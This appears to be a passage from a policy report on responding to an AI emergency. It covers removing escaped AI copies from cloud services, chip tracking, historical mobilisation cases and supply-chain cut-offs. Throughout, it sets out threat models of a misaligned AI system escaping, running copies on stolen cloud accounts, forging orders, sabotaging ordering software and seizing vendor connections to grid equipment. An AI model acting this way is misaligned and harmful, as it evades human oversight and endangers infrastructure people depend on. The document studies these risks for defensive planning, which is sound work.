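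The companies would first have to recognise the copies. They can see who is paying and how busy the chips are, but they do not normally inspect what customers run. An AI system using a stolen account looks like the account's owner. Barnett and colleagues recommend strict identity checks at cloud companies, banks and online freelance marketplaces to make it harder for an AI system to rent machines and earn money. These checks would slow the growth of new copies, and inspecting existing customers would speed up the removal of copies already running. If the companies cannot tell which customers are affected, they would have to suspend all large AI workloads. That would be expensive, but most hospitals and payment systems could keep operating because they mostly run on ordinary processors.

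Authorities also need to know where the chips are. Barnett and colleagues rate tracking shipments and inspecting data centres as technically ready. They give their lowest readiness rating to chips that report their own location and to monitoring consumer hardware. They want international tracking to start soon because it gets harder as more chips go untracked. Some chips are already untracked because they were smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. At two chips per copy, 140,000 chips could run 70,000 copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

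Foreign data centres are a harder problem than unknown ones. An American official can order an American company to suspend service to its customers, if the law allows it, but can only ask a Chinese company to do so, perhaps through the new channel for AI incidents. One large country that declined or hesitated could give the system somewhere to recover. Conficker's opponents got registries in more than 100 countries to help block web addresses that nobody used. That was a much smaller request than asking a government to turn off its most valuable computers on another government's word.

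This option is more likely to work early in an incident. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable system escapes when it still depends on a few identifiable computers and has not yet built up reserves. Switching off one data centre might be enough then, and would fall in the mildest of his severity classes. To use this period, officials need to know before an incident whom to call at each large site at any hour, and that person needs permission to switch the site off.

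## Mobilising a country after a surprise

If switching off the computers fails, or ruins a lot of equipment, a government may run out of trained crews, clean computers and spare parts. It then has to create more while the emergency continues. No country has had to do this because of an AI system, so the evidence comes by analogy from a war, a pandemic and an energy crisis. The well-documented dates in those cases show how long leaders took to recognise that ordinary measures would not be enough and to decide on extraordinary ones, and how long it took to deliver results at scale.

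### American industry and Pearl Harbor

The standard example of rapid mobilisation is the American car industry's switch to making weapons after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. On 4 January 1942 the federal price administrator ordered carmakers to stop civilian production from 1 February, sooner than they had expected, according to Defense Media Network's *Automobile Factories Switched to War Production as America Entered World War II*. On 16 January President Roosevelt created the War Production Board to direct industry and share out raw materials. The last civilian car left the production line on 10 February, 65 days after the attack, according to Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization*. By July about 95% of the industry was working on defence, according to Wanek's *Arsenal in Transition* (2026).

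The United States had prepared extensively before Pearl Harbor. In 1938 Congress approved small contracts that paid manufacturers to practise making weapons. Winchester estimated that its contract let it start full production of the army's M1 rifle a year sooner. After Germany attacked France in May 1940, the government began building ammunition plants for private companies to run. *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker, 2025) reports that 57% of the War Department's new plant construction was complete by the time the country entered the war. Critics had complained that the army was building more powder and shell factories than it needed, but after Pearl Harbor the number seemed too small.

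Deliveries of most American munitions did not peak until late 1943 or 1944. Planners had assumed that mobilisation would take 18 months. Coolidge Review's *The Private Sector Goes to War* considers that estimate accurate, because American industry had largely transformed itself by Pearl Harbor, 18 months after the former General Motors president William Knudsen began organising production. Hacker puts it at several years. The figures differ mainly because the shorter one is the time taken to get many of the factories ready and the longer one is the time taken to produce the weapons, which matters more to an army at war.

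Some of the delay was political. Carmakers were enjoying their best sales since the Depression and did not want to give them up for risky government contracts. They estimated that close to 15% of their factory space could make weapons, while other estimates went up to 50%. In 1941 one federal agency negotiated a 20% cut in car production and another announced a 50% cut without consulting it, before the two agencies settled on 43%.

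Other delays were physical. New machine tools took 6 to 12 months to arrive, because about 200 small firms made most of them and feared bankruptcy if they expanded and the orders then stopped. Planning errors added to the delays. According to Gropman, military planners estimated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of war, but the real figure was nearly a million tons.

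### Covid-19

On 31 December 2019 health officials in Wuhan, China, announced a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and on 20 January the government confirmed that the virus spread between people. Advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) disagreed on 23 January about whether the outbreak was an international emergency. WHO declared one a week later, 30 days after the Wuhan announcement. The United States declared a public health emergency the next day but did not declare a national emergency until 13 March. The independent panel that later reviewed the world's response called February 2020 a lost month.

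Usable tests came first. By 13 January WHO had published a German laboratory's instructions for making one, but some countries put tests into use much faster than others. On 27 January, when South Korea had four known cases, its officials asked companies to develop tests and promised quick approval. They approved the first on 4 February, and by the end of the month laboratories were testing more than 10,000 people a day. In the United States, the federal disease-control agency sent out its own test in early February, but many laboratories could not get it to work properly. Regulators did not let most of them use their own tests until 29 February.

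Vaccines took longer, but they were still developed faster than any before them. A new vaccine usually takes about ten years or longer, according to GAO, the US government's audit office. Moderna, an American company, and government scientists settled on a design two days after the genome appeared, and a volunteer received the first dose on 16 March. On 15 May the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop and manufacture vaccines. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, and the United States followed on 11 December.

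Vaccinating the population took months after the first authorisation. The US government had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020 but reached about 2.8 million. Half of American adults had completed their vaccinations by 25 May 2021. About 300,000 Americans had died of Covid-19 before the first authorisation, so even this response came too late for many people.

### Germany's first gas terminal

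In 2021 Germany got more than half of its imported gas from Russia by pipeline, and it had no terminal for receiving liquefied natural gas (LNG) by ship. As late as October of that year, officials wrote a report favouring more Russian gas, according to The National's *Germany ready for winter with 'speedy' new gas terminal tapping global market* (2022). Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Three days later Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced two LNG terminals, at Wilhelmshaven and Brunsbüttel.

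The government chartered ships that turn liquefied natural gas back into gas, so Wilhelmshaven needed only a jetty and a pipeline. According to *Wilhelmshaven*, by the jetty's builder, Niedersachsen Ports, the authorities allowed an early start on 1 May, workers drove the first pile on 5 May, and the jetty was finished 194 days later. Scholz opened the terminal on 17 December.

Germany's liquefied natural gas (LNG) terminal in Wilhelmshaven opened 293 days after it was announced, which matches the figure of just under ten months in DW's *Germany*. The German government made the project sound faster than it was. The German Federal Chancellor's *Liquefied natural gas (LNG) terminal opens in Wilhelmshaven* gives less than 200 days "from planning to commissioning" and quotes Scholz calling this a world record, but that figure fits only the jetty. Companies had also been planning a terminal there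 since at least 2017.

Russia stopped delivering gas through its main pipeline to Germany around the end of August, three and a half months before the terminal opened. Germany coped by filling its storage sites, importing more from its neighbours and using about 14% less gas. In 2023, all its LNG terminals together supplied about 7% of its gas imports.

### The time each stage took

In the table, recognition time is counted from the starting event, decision time from recognition, and the last two columns from the decision. Depending on the case, "at scale" means peak munitions output, 10,000 tests a day, half of American adults vaccinated, or three German terminals in operation.

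| Case | Count starts | Recognition | Decision | First results | At scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rearmament | 1 September 1939, invasion of Poland | 8 months | Under 2 months | 18 months | About 3½ years |
| Full US conversion | 7 December 1941, Pearl Harbor | Same day | 40 days | About 6 months | Nearly 2 years |
| Covid-19 tests, South Korea | 31 December 2019 | 20 days, to its first case | 7 days | 8 days | About 4 weeks |
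| Covid-19 vaccines, US | 31 December 2019 | 30 days | 106 days | 210 days | 375 days |
| German gas terminals | 24 February 2022, invasion of Ukraine | Same day | 3 days | 293 days | About 14 months |

The recognition times depend heavily on where the count starts. Germany recognised the danger within a day if the count starts at Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but took eight years if it starts at the annexation of Crimea. The times in the other columns are more reliable. After an obvious attack, countries decided what to do within days or weeks, and delivery then took most of the time.

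The cases also suggest how quickly a government can act. It can redirect existing resources within weeks, as South Korea did with its laboratories. Within months it can install equipment that is already built or finish a product that scientists have half developed, but creating new industrial capacity takes years.

### What made the fast steps fast

Earlier work helped in every case. Research on related coronaviruses had shown scientists which part of the virus to copy, and several companies had already tested vaccines of the same type on people. At Wilhelmshaven, a chemical company's jetty was ready to be extended, Niedersachsen Ports had already done a feasibility study, and the ship had been built in 2018. New American munitions factories could draw on managers from companies such as Quaker Oats, which ran shell-loading plants although it had never made shells. Those plants took an average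 of nine months to build.

Suspending rules also saved time, though less than politicians tend to claim. Germany's LNG Acceleration Act temporarily exempted terminals from some requirements, mainly environmental assessments, according to S&P Global. But it took effect on 1 June 2022, nearly four weeks after workers had driven the first pile at Wilhelmshaven under an ordinary early-start permit. Vaccine developers kept the large final trials and saved time by overlapping steps that are normally done in sequence, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). South Korea approved tests quickly under a law it had passed after a 2015 outbreak of another coronavirus. That may be the best model, because officials had already decided which rules they could relax and who could relax them.

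Guaranteed purchases let companies spend money before they knew whether anyone would need the product. By 15 October 2020 the US government had committed more than $10 billion to six vaccine candidates, using different technologies in case some failed. America First Policy Institute's *Operation Warp Speed* credits this approach and the overlapping steps for an authorised vaccine within 11 months of the genome's publication. The institute is close to the Trump administration, which ran the programme. The case is weaker for Pfizer's vaccine, which came first, because Pfizer took no American money for development, though it got an advance order worth nearly $2 billion. In 1941 the government solved the machine-tool makers' problem in a similar way, by buying a surplus of tools itself.

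The evidence for putting a single person in charge is the weakest. Roosevelt tried four mobilisation agencies before Pearl Harbor, and Gropman considers all of them failures. The War Production Board that followed also lacked the power to settle disputes, because the army and navy kept control of their own purchasing. Nobody had effective authority over the whole effort until May 1943. By then the government had finished most of its munitions plants and the carmakers had converted to war production. The confusion still caused waste. Some factories opened with no prospect of getting raw materials, and locomotive works made tanks when the country needed locomotives more. A single leader would probably have reduced the waste, but could not have got the machine tools delivered much sooner.

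### Whether the successes are a fair guide

Historians and policy analysts disagree about whether the United States could repeat its wartime mobilisation. The U.S. Army's *Forging America's 21st Century Defense Industrial Base* argues that wartime production came from deliberate choices that the country can make again, starting with clear and steady orders to industry. Gropman agrees that it was no miracle but credits conditions that are harder to repeat, such as abundant raw materials, a large skilled workforce and two oceans that kept bombers away. Hacker considers the wartime record more useful as an aspiration than as a model, because American manufacturing now depends on global supply chains and adversaries can reach American factories. Modern War Institute's *What If Our Assumptions About a War with China Are Wrong?* questions whether industry would expand quickly once a war began,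 given that Roosevelt started the earlier expansion two years before Pearl Harbor.

The sceptics have the better argument about speed. The army's article is persuasive about what to do, but it also says that the American military now takes nearly 12 years to deliver a new capability, and good choices in a crisis would not remove all of that delay.

Another reason for caution is that people remember the mobilisations that worked. In the First World War, American forces fought largely with French and British munitions, although the war was already 32 months old when the United States joined. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing within about two years, but none has yet been approved. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million artillery shells within a year but delivered about half.

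Even the successful programmes had failures. Of the six vaccine candidates that the US government was backing in October 2020, regulators had authorised two by the end of the year, and two never received American authorisation. Two other German terminals did not match the speed at Wilhelmshaven, which Scholz said should be an example for other projects, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Speedy LNG terminal opening should set pace for infrastructure modernisation*. Brunsbüttel, announced on the same day as Wilhelmshaven, was not in regular operation until spring 2023, and a terminal at Stade missed its planned opening in the winter of 2023–24 by more than a year. A government planning for an AI emergency should therefore treat the table's times as close to the best it could hope for.

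### When the opponent can interfere

Unlike a virus or Russia's army in Ukraine, a capable hostile or misaligned AI system might be inside the networks that officials use to find suppliers, pay them and direct deliveries. It could read emails, cancel purchase orders, or change a drawing slightly so that a thousand new parts did not fit. The error might go unnoticed until the parts arrived.

Industry also relies on those networks far more than it did in 1942, when factories ran on paper. If a government wanted replacement equipment from a carmaker whose systems were down, as Jaguar Land Rover's were in 2025, it would first have to get those systems working.

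A country can still mobilise when the people organising its response are under attack. In the second half of 1941, the Soviet Union moved more than 1,500 factories east while the German army advanced, and Gropman rates Soviet wartime production as outstanding.

Ukraine is a more recent case that involves infrastructure. Hours before the invasion in February 2022, its grid operator disconnected from the Russian system for a planned three-day test and never reconnected. Engineers joined the grid to continental Europe's on 16 March, 20 days into the war and about a year ahead of schedule. They had been preparing since 2017, so the war sped up only the last step. Managers in both countries could also generally trust the orders they received. An AI system that forged messages could slow a mobilisation even if it damaged nothing, because people would have to confirm every order by courier or in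 person.

### How much AI could shorten the work

AI systems could also help the people organising the response. The War Production Board grew to 20,000 employees, many of whom worked out how much steel, copper and aluminium each manufacturer needed. An AI system with good records could do much of that work in days and might catch an error as large as the one about copper.

AI would save less time where the work is physical. The Wilhelmshaven terminal took 293 days from Scholz's announcement to opening, including 67 days before workers drove the first pile. If AI had halved those 67 days, the terminal would have opened about a month earlier, a saving of 11%. Designing Moderna's vaccine took two days out of 11 months. Most of the rest went on manufacturing doses and on trials, which had to continue until enough volunteers had caught the virus.

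Replacement software for control systems is more promising, because much of the work is writing and testing it. But during an emergency caused by one AI system, responders would have to trust another to write the software. Running the second system on isolated computers would keep the first one out, but it would not guarantee that the software was sound. Engineers would still have to check it, and there may be too few of them.

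### What mobilisation could do in an AI emergency

None of these programmes would have helped contain the AI agents of July 2026. OpenAI stopped the last version of its model within three weeks of the attack, while even South Korea's testing programme took about five weeks from the first known case to reach 10,000 people a day. Mobilisation would matter for restoring services after a destructive attack, or in a long struggle against a system that nobody had managed to remove.

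Replacing damaged equipment most resembles rearmament. Manufacturers with spare capacity can add shifts within weeks, but others need new buildings and machine tools, which would take one to three years, judging by the American record.

Building control systems isolated from outside networks is more like building the gas terminal, because most of the parts exist and engineers know the sites. But the job is larger. Only 30 to 40 people worked on the jetty on a typical day, whereas a country might need isolated controls at hundreds of plants with equipment of different ages. The first few plants might be ready within months, but the whole programme would take much longer.

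Training people to operate equipment by hand could go faster, because trained people can teach others. Suppose a country has 20 instructors, who each teach ten students in a four-week course. If only those 20 teach, they train 200 people per course and need a year to train 2,600. If one graduate in five stays on to teach, the first three courses train 200, 600 and 1,800 people, for a total of 2,600 in 12 weeks. Starting with only five instructors, this would take 20 weeks. A country with no experienced operators left can't start at all. Keeping even a few instructors in practice therefore matters more than deciding in advance how many people to train.

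Anything responders need in the first days has to be ready beforehand. This includes legal authority to order a shutdown, clean backups stored offline, a way to communicate that does not depend on the affected networks, and manual controls on essential equipment. A government cannot quickly add manual controls to a thousand pumps while an AI system is operating them.

Some measures lose most of their value once the emergency begins. Wasil and colleagues recommend protecting the weights of powerful models before developers build dangerous systems, because a theft could seriously weaken any later response. They also want government auditors working inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Such auditors might have shortened the delay in 2026, when OpenAI's staff knew about the message board for weeks and nobody acted. They would need months to learn how a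 company works, so appointing them after an incident would be too late.

A reserve of manufacturers falls between preparation and mobilisation. A committee of the US House of Representatives has proposed a Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network, in which ordinary companies would prepare in peacetime to switch to defence work when the government asked. Wanek supports the idea but considers the proposed $131 million far too little. The same arrangement could cover industrial controllers and electrical equipment, with small practice orders like Winchester's to test which companies can make them.

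Governments find it hard to pay for preparations such as spare controllers and practised crews when nothing has gone wrong. Jackson argues that if AI accidents become routine, countries able to absorb them could eventually gain more from AI than countries that adopted it first. If he is right, these preparations would pay for themselves in ordinary years, even if no AI system ever attacked a power grid.

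## When an adversary controls the supplies the response needs

Spare controllers and practised crews help only while parts keep arriving, and an adversary may control the supply of those parts. A state can refuse to sell what its factories make. A supplier, or an intruder in the supplier's computers, can remotely access installed equipment. An AI system can run the software used to order, route and store goods.

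When a supplier refuses to sell, shortages develop over weeks or months, and other governments can bargain for supply to resume. When a supplier switches off equipment remotely, the harm is immediate, but the owners can prevent a repeat by cutting the supplier's connection. An AI system in the ordering software can stop deliveries even while the warehouses are full, and it affects domestic goods as much as imports.

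The real cases below are trade disputes, a war and an ordinary cyberattack, so they apply to an AI system only by analogy.

### Stock and lead time

When supplies of a part stop, two numbers determine how long customers go without it. If the stock lasts S days and a substitute takes L days to arrive, then

gap = L − S

as long as L is greater than S. Otherwise the substitute arrives before the stock runs out. L is the substitute's lead time (the time between ordering a part and receiving it), so the formula assumes that buyers order on the day of the cut-off. If they are going to run out anyway, each day they wait adds a day to the gap.

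Large power transformers, which change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and cities, have some of the longest lead times of any grid equipment. They can weigh several hundred tonnes and usually have to match a particular site. A 2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found an average lead time of 128 weeks, and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid, according to POWER magazine. The average was around 50 weeks in 2021, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer*. Lead times may have fallen since the survey, because the American shortage has eased. Wood Mackenzie estimated the shortage at 30% of demand in 2025, and its *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment set to worsen critical transformer* (2026) puts it at 15% in 2026.

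In the table, an invented group of utilities has 12 usable spares and normally loses one transformer a month to ordinary faults.

| Situation | Stock lasts (S) | Substitute takes (L) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deliveries stop | 365 days | 896 days | 531 days |
| Imports stop, but domestic makers still deliver a fifth of what the group needs | 456 days | 896 days | 440 days |
| All deliveries stop after an attack has used up eight of the spares | 122 days | 896 days | 774 days |
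| The same, but emergency orders go to the head of the queue | 122 days | 350 days | 228 days |

A cut-off alone would do no harm for a year, which leaves time to negotiate. It is much more dangerous after an attack has used up most of the spares. The last row uses the 2021 average of 50 weeks as a rough estimate of how long a transformer takes when the queue is short. On that assumption, more than half of the 128 weeks is spent waiting for a production slot, and a government that could decide whose order came first would save 546 days without adding factory capacity.

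Roughly 80% of the large power transformers used in the United States are imported, according to the investment blog Awesome Capital's *Power transformer lead times hit record* (2026). Many come from friendly countries such as Mexico and South Korea, and Wood Mackenzie says American utilities have largely avoided Chinese suppliers. China therefore could not cut off all of these imports, but an AI system that disrupted the ports might, because it would stop shipments from every country. Domestic makers would then have to fill all the orders with a fifth of the capacity, so a substitute would take longer than 896 days. They also depend on a single American producer, Cleveland-Cliffs, for the special steel in a transformer's core.

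### China's rare-earth controls

China has far more control over rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some are used in the powerful magnets in electric motors, including the motors of cranes and robots. Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026) cites International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that China refines about 91% of the rare earths used in magnets and makes about 94% of sintered permanent magnets, the main high-performance type.

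On 4 April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began to require a licence for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Shipments fell while officials considered applications, although China had not banned exports. By early June, officials had approved only about a quarter of applications from European car suppliers, according to the suppliers' association. Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift car on 26 May, 52 days after the controls began, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week that month. After talks in London in June, China approved licences faster, and the United States lifted restrictions on selling China ethane, jet-engine parts and chip-design software.

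In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, which covered even foreign-made products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths. Three weeks later Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to pause them for a year. Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA na disputa* (2026) reports that the deal also included general licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. In return, the United States kept several tariffs suspended, including an additional 100% tariff due that month.

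China now extends the pause for short periods. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Later that month it extended a separate pause on restrictions covering gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The pause never covered the licences of April 2025, which still apply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

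Japan has suffered most from those licences. It needs yttrium for chip-making equipment and for the coatings that protect jet engines and gas turbines from heat. After a diplomatic dispute over Taiwan, China's shipments of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 888 tons in the first nine months of 2025 to about 18 tons in the same months of 2026, according to Dünya's *Çin kritik metal sevkiyatını kıstı* (2026). *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen* (Kern, 2026) cites a report of 20 October that Japan was months from running out. The Australian company Lynas does not expect to start producing yttrium until 2028.

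Suppose Japan's stock lasts 90 days from the date of that report and Lynas can supply everything Japan needs from 1 January 2028. Then L is 438 days and the gap is 348 days. The real gap could easily be longer, since new plants seldom start at full output.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia is a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and industrial equipment, owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government restricted major changes to Nexperia's assets and operations for a year, because it feared that the company's technology and production would move to China. A Dutch court also suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan that packaged and tested chips made largely in Europe, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia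 Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Honda stopped production at a car plant in Mexico on 28 October, 24 days after the ban.

Carmakers probably kept small stocks because the chips were cheap and had been easy to buy. But a shortage of one cheap chip can delay a whole car, and engineers have to test a replacement before using it.

China began to allow exports for civilian use in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. The European Union was still worried enough about a shortage to consider temporarily lifting new sanctions on another Chinese chipmaker, according to CNews' *Китай наносит ответный удар. Заморожены активы мятежного производителя микросхем Nexperia* (2026).

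By then the company had split. Its headquarters had stopped sending wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) to Dongguan, and the Chinese subsidiaries had stopped following its instructions. Each half therefore had to replace what the other had supplied:

- The Chinese half needed wafers. It says it went from losing its supply to mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers in under 11 months, according to Zhang (2026), in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*. It also claims to deliver some components in 4 to 6 weeks instead of 12 to 16, according to ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026), though it is still moving other products to the new wafers.
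- The Dutch half needed packaging. It expanded its plant in Malaysia, but its interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in November 2026 that output still fell short of demand, according to 聯合新聞網's *安世半導體執行長：仍可能與中國業務重新合併* (2026).

Some of the remaining shortage is unrelated to China. CNA's *Chipmakers warn AI demand is creating bottlenecks in automotive supply chain* reports that competitors have moved capacity from basic chips to more profitable ones for AI data centres. Even so, replacing one production step for a very simple chip has taken each half about a year, and the Dutch half has not finished.

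The two sides are now fighting in court. In August 2026 a Chinese court froze about $318 million of Nexperia's assets until August 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). In November Nexperia sued Wingtech for damages that Wingtech puts at $2 billion, according to Reuters' *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*.

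### Natural rubber in 1942

The United States faced a much larger cut-off in early 1942, when Japan conquered Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, the source of about 90% of American rubber. Without rubber, the country could not make tyres for its lorries, aircraft or ambulances.

The government acted before the plantations fell. It banned sales of new tyres on 11 December 1941, four days after Pearl Harbor, and began rationing them on 5 January. In September 1942 a committee led by the financier Bernard Baruch recommended a national speed limit of 35 miles per hour and nationwide petrol rationing, which started on 1 December, mainly to save tyres.

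The stock of natural rubber at the end of 1941 was about 530,000 tons, enough for 250 days at that year's rate of use. Synthetic rubber production took about two years to reach a large scale, rising from a few thousand tons in 1941 to about 230,000 tons in 1943 and more than 700,000 tons in 1944. The formula therefore gives a gap of about 480 days.

Halving consumption doubled the life of the stock to 500 days. About 280,000 tons still reached the country in 1942, enough for another 260 days at the reduced rate. Together, the stock and the new supply covered the two years with a month to spare.

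Work on the replacement, synthetic rubber, had also begun before the United States entered the war. German chemists had developed the main type before the war started, and the American government had ordered four small plants in 1941. Within two weeks of Pearl Harbor, the big rubber companies agreed to share their patents. The government then spent about $700 million on the plants, as part of the wider conversion of industry to war production.

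### Equipment that suppliers can reach

Manufacturers of cranes, inverters and many other machines often connect to them after the sale to diagnose faults and update software. An adversary could use the same connections to stop the machines.

The Chinese state-owned company ZPMC made about 80% of the cranes that move containers between ship and shore at American ports. In September 2024, two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that some of these cranes contained mobile-phone modems that the ports had not ordered. The committees warned that the modems could bypass a port's security, but they documented no sabotage. ZPMC says its cranes pose no cybersecurity risk, and the association of American ports said it knew of no breach. An unordered modem is a route into the crane that the port had not agreed to, but it is not evidence of bad intent, because modems are common in maintenance.

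The evidence on solar inverters, which convert the output of solar panels for use on the grid, is weaker still. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources and did not say how many inverters had been examined, according to pv magazine's *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters*. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected that the United States was stretching national security to smear China.

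The US Department of Energy has since had about 30 inverters inspected. Two communicated in ways that differed from their documentation, which the department judged unintentional, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices in Chinese solar* (2026). This makes widespread tampering unlikely, but 30 is a small sample. If one inverter in 20 contained a malicious device, there would be a 21% chance that a random sample of 30 included none of them.

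In the clearest case of remotely disabled inverters, the motive was apparently commercial. In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed an instruction to contact the supplier. Another company, Sol-Ark, had the exclusive right to sell Deye's inverters there. Deye said that an automatic check had locked devices sold without authorisation and that nobody had switched them off by hand. Even if that is true, the manufacturer's software disabled equipment that customers relied on.

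The Department of Energy concluded that one compromised inverter was unlikely to affect the whole grid, according to *US grid equipment ban a 'political show,' contradicts real industrial needs* (Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. That is true but not very reassuring, because one manufacturer may be able to reach hundreds of thousands of inverters at once. China has about 80% of the world's capacity to make solar and battery inverters, according to Mint's *Trump Signs Order to Ban Some Foreign Energy Equipment From Grid*. Continental Europe's grid keeps enough reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. Switching off 300,000 home inverters of 10 kilowatts each at midday would use all of it.

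Even if the manufacturer is not hostile, an AI system could break into the manufacturer's computers and secretly use its connections to the inverters. The manufacturer's denials would then be sincere. Inspecting inverters for hidden parts would not reveal this danger, because the attack would use the official connection.

### An AI system in the ordering software

An AI system that runs a distributor's software can cause a shortage by cancelling orders or putting hospitals at the end of the queue, even when the goods are in the warehouse.

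Criminals disabled the computers of the Japanese brewer Asahi on 29 September 2025. Its six Japanese breweries were working again by 2 October, but staff had to take orders by hand, and shops ran short of beer. Asahi resumed electronic ordering only in early December, about two months after the attack. Maersk and Jaguar Land Rover similarly could not fully use their ships and factories without their computers, but managers at all three companies at least knew that the software had failed.

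False records could be worse than no records, because people go on trusting them. Suppose a hospital group's software shows 60 days' stock of a drug when only 20 days' stock remains. The usual supplier stops deliveries, and a substitute would take 40 days to arrive. The managers wait 15 days before ordering it, in case deliveries resume. If the records were right, the substitute would arrive on day 55, five days before the drug ran out. But the drug runs out on day 20, and patients go without for 35 days.

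A weekly count of the most important goods would catch this, and it costs far less than a second factory.

### How shortages would slow the response

Inventories delay the detection of a cut-off as well as its harm. The first car plants halted 24 and 52 days after the cut-offs of 2025, so a company that watches only its production lines might take roughly that long to notice an unannounced cut-off. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects inventories to hide the effect of rare-earth restrictions on companies' finances at first, according to Antena 3's *China pregătește noi restricții la exporturi*.

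Finding the cause takes longer when an adversary controls the supplies, because late deliveries have many innocent explanations. To a buyer, a licence that an official is deliberately withholding looks like one stuck in a backlog. If an AI system delays a thousand purchase orders by a week, the delay may look like congestion at a port. The records that would show the cause may belong to a foreign supplier or shipping company that has no duty to share them.

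Dependence on the suspected adversary also affects what governments are willing to do. The European Union considered lifting sanctions to keep its car plants supplied, and Japan asked the United States to press China over yttrium. A government that needed electrical transformers from the state it suspected would have a reason to delay accusing it.

Long lead times are also a reason to act sooner. In the earlier example of a national grid, manual control was worthwhile if the chance of damage that took 30 days to repair exceeded one in 30. If replacements took 128 weeks, the same calculation would give a threshold of about one in 900. The actual threshold would be higher, because engineers could reconnect many customers by other routes, but it would still be below one in 30. Operators who know that they cannot replace a transformer should disconnect it on weaker evidence.

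Containment could require a foreign company's help. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted to shut down particular robots, drones and vehicles, but did not know which ones were in use in the country or which were most at risk. Smith and colleagues report that many of the robots might be imports, so any arrangement to switch them off would have to include foreign companies. Some players suggested physical shutdown switches, because a compromised robot may not respond to a command.

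The remote connection that makes an imported robot dangerous may also be the quickest way to stop it. A manufacturer could send one command to 50,000 robots, whereas owners without its help would have to find and unplug each one. If the manufacturer's government forbade it to help, or the AI system had locked it out, owners could stop the robots only by using the switch on each machine.

Restoration would suffer most, since it uses the most parts. It also needs specialists. Antena 3 mentions persistent rumours that China does not let engineers travel to service the Chinese-made equipment in some Western magnet factories. Nobody has confirmed this, but such a restriction would be an easy way to slow repairs without stopping any shipments.

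### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Example | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | A year of yttrium oxide for Japan | Weeks, if bought before the cut-off | About $11 million at the Chinese price |
| Shared spares | Transformers that utilities already own | Days to weeks | Low, mainly transport and installation |
| Second supplier | Packaging of Nexperia's chips in Malaysia | More than a year | A new or larger factory |
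| Substitution | Synthetic rubber | About 2 years | About $700 million in the 1940s |

The yttrium figure assumes that Japan needs about 1,180 tons a year, its import rate in early 2025. Kern reports prices of $9,144 a ton in China and about $1.15 million a ton in Europe. At the European price, the same stockpile would cost nearly $1.4 billion, assuming that much were for sale. Governments should therefore buy early when a material is cheap and has no quick substitute.

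Economist Daniel Gros of Bocconi University argues that stockpiles protect against a temporary cut-off more cheaply than new mines and processing plants, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína teljes embargó nélkül is nyomás alatt tarthatja az európai autóipart* (2026). Investors in such plants cannot be sure of a return while Chinese supplies continue. He seems right about short interruptions, but a stockpile only increases S. If L is several years, a government also has to pay someone to reduce it.

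L will stay long for rare-earth magnets. According to the IEA estimates in Global Rift, all production planned outside China would meet well under a fifth of world demand in 2035.

Utilities can share spare transformers quickly if they fit. In a test in 2012, American engineers moved three specially designed transformers from St Louis to Houston and had them running within a week. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Distribution Transformer Webinar Text Alternative*, the smaller transformers that supply neighbourhoods are difficult to lend in an emergency because nearly 40,000 designs are in use in the United States. Reducing the number of designs would make lending easier, but it would also leave more sites with the same weaknesses.

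American utilities also have a scheme that obliges members to sell one another spare large transformers if the president declares an emergency after an act of terrorism. An attack by a misaligned AI system might not count as terrorism. The members could fix this now by changing a definition, at almost no cost.

Banning a rival's equipment reduces one danger but increases another. In July 2026 American regulators stopped authorising new models of foreign-produced inverters and advanced robots, wherever the manufacturer is based, according to PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters*. According to The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Regarding Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026), an order President Trump signed in August lets the energy secretary block purchases of foreign grid equipment that carry an undue risk of sabotage, unauthorised access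 or supply disruption, but is not a blanket ban. The detailed rules are due by 24 December 2026.

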